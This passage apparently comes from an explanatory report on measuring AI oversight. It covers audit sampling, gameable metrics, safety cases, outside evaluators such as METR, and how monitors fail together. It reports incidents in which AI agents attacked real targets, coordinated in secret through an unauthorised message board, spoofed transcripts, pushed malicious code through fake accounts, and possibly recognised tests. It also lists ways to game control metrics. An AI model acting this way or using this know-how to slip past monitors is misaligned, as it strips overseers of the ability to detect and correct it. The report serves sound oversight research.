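Reviewers can also read a random sample of unflagged runs, which may contain unanticipated misbehaviour. But serious violations are so rare that reviewers will seldom find one. With its original threshold, the invented company's monitor misses ten violations a month among almost 990,000 unflagged runs. The table shows how little an audit of 1,000 of these runs would reveal about the monitor.

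| Monitor's detection rate | Violations among unflagged runs | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 50 | 95% |
| 0% | 100 | 90% |

Even a monitor that catches nothing would usually pass. Reviewers would have to read about 256,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed violations.

Audits work much better for common problems. If 2% of runs break some minor rule, a sample of 1,000 runs will contain about 20 violations, enough to estimate the rate roughly and perhaps to notice a new pattern. Audits therefore complement planted violations, which can measure how well rare violations are detected, but only familiar kinds.

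An audit also depends on a complete list of runs. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so a random sample of the transcripts it searched could not have included that incident. Billing or computing records are a safer source for the list than the monitor's log, because they should include runs that the monitor never received.

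### Paired metrics

Some ways of gaming a metric make another number worse, so publishing the two together makes the gaming visible.

| Metric | Easy way to improve it without reducing risk | Number to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Make the agent refuse more tasks | Tasks finished within the rules |
| Number of alerts | Monitor less traffic | Coverage of each kind of traffic |
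| Recorded breach attempts | Log less | Share of staff's own test attempts that appear in the log |
| Precision | Flag only the obvious cases | Share of planted violations flagged |

Anthropic's unscreened contractor traffic shows the value of reporting alert counts with coverage. A report of zero flags from contractors could have been mistaken for good news unless it also showed that none of their messages had been screened.

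People can game the second number too. Suppose the invented company monitors 250,000 of its million monthly runs. It then starts monitoring another 600,000, all by agents that have no access to customer records. Coverage rises from 25% to 85%, but the company is no more likely to catch an agent altering those records. That is why the table includes coverage of each kind of traffic.

### Composite scores and minimum requirements

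A manager with a dozen metrics may want to combine them into one score. For example, three ways of monitoring the same agents might each be judged on coverage, the detection rate for examined runs, and the share of correct alerts that staff handle in time. A violation is stopped only if its run is examined, the monitor detects it, and staff handle the alert in time. If these steps fail independently, the share of violations stopped is the product of the three numbers.

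| Set-up | Coverage | Detection | Handled in time | Average | Violations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 98% | 98% | 35% | 77% | 34% |
| Even | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 42% |
| Minimal | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

The uneven set-up has the best average, although it stops fewer violations than the even one. Its excellent monitor makes up for slow staff in the average but not in practice. The uneven set-up would fail a rule that every part must reach at least 60%.

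Saparning's licensing proposal sets such minimums and permits weighted averages only for low-risk administrative uses. It also requires a check that all the necessary evidence is present before anyone calculates a score.

But the 60% rule accepts the minimal set-up, which stops fewer violations than the one it rejects. Minimums also give staff no reason to improve a part that already passes. The more minimums there are, the more often a good system fails by chance. A system with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of five minimums has only a 77% chance of meeting them all. When a company knows how the parts work together, as it does here, it should calculate the combined result and use the minimums as a safeguard.

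### Severity weights

Weighting violations by severity keeps a team from improving its score by fixing only trivial ones. The weights are a judgement about harm, and they can decide which agent looks safer. Suppose that one version of an agent commits 100 minor violations and one severe one, while another commits 20 minor violations and two severe ones. If a severe violation counts as *w* minor ones, the totals are

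**first version: 100 + *w*; second version: 20 + 2*w***

The totals are equal at *w* = 80, so the second version is better only if a severe violation is less than 80 times as bad as a minor one. Publishing this break-even point lets readers apply their own judgement, whereas a single weighted score hides the choice of weight.

The example also shows how much a weighted score can depend on chance, since one severe violation against two is hardly evidence of a difference. Someone must also decide which violations are severe, and a team with a target to meet has a reason to choose the lower severity category. Yu and colleagues found benchmarks with no principled basis for their severity levels. Some relied on their creators' judgement or on labels from an AI model, and others gave no reason.

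### Secret and rotating tests

A model can learn the answers to a public test, and its developers can tune it to a private test that they use too often. Keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly addresses both problems. Developers keep some monitors out of training for the same reason.

The advantage of a new test is that nobody could have tuned existing models to it. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, for example, did not exist when the models it scored were trained. Biased reasoning is a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and Anthropic had not tracked it closely until the cybersecurity incidents. Staff then wrote 12 scenarios, ran each five times per model, and had an AI grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

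The comparison may still make them look somewhat better than they are, because staff built the test from scenarios that had led Mythos 5 and other models to reason in biased ways. Anthropic has since made its simulated versions of the incidents a standard part of pre-release testing, so the test is no longer new and good results from future models will be weaker evidence.

Replacing a test also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, because a lower violation rate may mean only that the new items are easier. Developers can check this by testing the same model on both sets of items before they retire the old set.

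### Measurement by outsiders

Staff who built a control measure may share its blind spots, and they may have an interest in a good result. An outside evaluator is less likely to have either problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more.

METR also spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Counting escapes would not reveal this coordination.

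In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four cybersecurity incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority it needs. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw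 any authority it grants.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it does more than approve the company's work. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August misalignment assessment, but made no redactions. It did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

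*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. This conflicts with keeping tests secret. Publishing test items after retiring them would serve both aims, though it would not help with commercial secrets.

A second opinion can also show where the evidence is inconclusive. AISI and Anthropic both examined the test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations, and published their reports together. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

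### Triggers instead of targets

A company can reduce the pressure to optimise a metric by using it to decide when to investigate, without rewarding anyone for a good value. The invented company, which records about 600 breach attempts in a normal month, could open an inquiry whenever the count falls below 450 or rises above 750. A count of zero, which would earn a bonus if the company rewarded low counts, would then prompt someone to check whether the network was open or the log was broken.

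A warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is serious, so crossing it does not prove that the risk is high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

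Triggers fail if nobody responds, as happened when OpenAI's staff saw a sign of probing in May and did not act on it. They also fail if the response is so disruptive that people avoid setting them off, because the trigger then works like a target. Having too many triggers leads to frequent false alarms. If a company checks 20 metrics every week and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 64% of weeks. Reducing the chance to 1% each lowers this to 18%, but real changes then have to be larger before anyone notices.

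### Structured safety arguments

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, divides the overall claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims. It links each one to evidence and states what would defeat it, meaning what discovery would make the evidence insufficient. This prevents a company from using a good number to support a claim that the number has little to do with. The invented company's argument might include these lines:

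| Claim | Supporting metric | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives nearly all risky runs | Coverage of each kind of traffic | A harmless test message that never appears in the log |
| It flags most serious violations that it receives | 170 of 200 planted violations flagged | A real violation of a kind that nobody planted, or a change to the monitor since the test |
| The agent rarely attempts serious harm | Violation rate in secret tests | Signs that the agent recognises the tests |

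*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with one internal review and one by METR. METR (2025) listed evidence that included capability tests, an alignment audit, trials on models built to misbehave, the behaviour of released models and information about safeguards. None of these could support the conclusion alone, so the argument that connects them needs as much scrutiny as the individual results.

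One of Anthropic's claims about its incidents shows why it helps to name a defeater in advance. In July 2026 the company said, based on its models' written reasoning, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Staff later restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. If the belief had caused the attack, this should have changed the model's behaviour, but it made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim.

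A well-organised argument can still be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered poor evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Cotra adds that most companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. A claim with no possible defeater has the same fault.

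### When several measures fail together

The main objection to all these remedies is that people can game every added metric and that each one takes attention. If 170 planted cases a month reached reviewers who can read 50 cases a week, reading them would take more than three weeks and leave less than one week for real alerts.

Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, but the advantage shrinks if a single fault can defeat them all. Suppose a dangerous agent has a 20% chance of passing each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, it has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of passing all three. But if half of that 20% comes from a fault that defeats every check, such as a forged log, the agent's chance of passing all three is about 10%. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot reduce it below 10%.

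Anthropic's replays of its three main incidents give some support to the reply. Auto mode failed only with the internal research model, and the monitors that read the models' reasoning failed only with Mythos 5, so together they would have caught all three. But three incidents are too few to show how often both methods fail at once.

Measures are likely to share errors when they depend on the same information. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed. A violation rate, a breach count and an anomaly score calculated from those transcripts could all be wrong. Tests run by several organisations can share an error too, if the model recognises that it is being tested. Two AI judges may make the same mistakes if they are versions of the same model.

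Planted violations can show how much two monitors' errors overlap. Suppose one monitor misses 40 of 200 planted violations and another misses 60. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 12 (200 × 20% × 30%), so adding the second monitor would catch 28 more. If both miss 35, the second monitor catches only five more, and the company would probably gain more from a monitor that uses different information.
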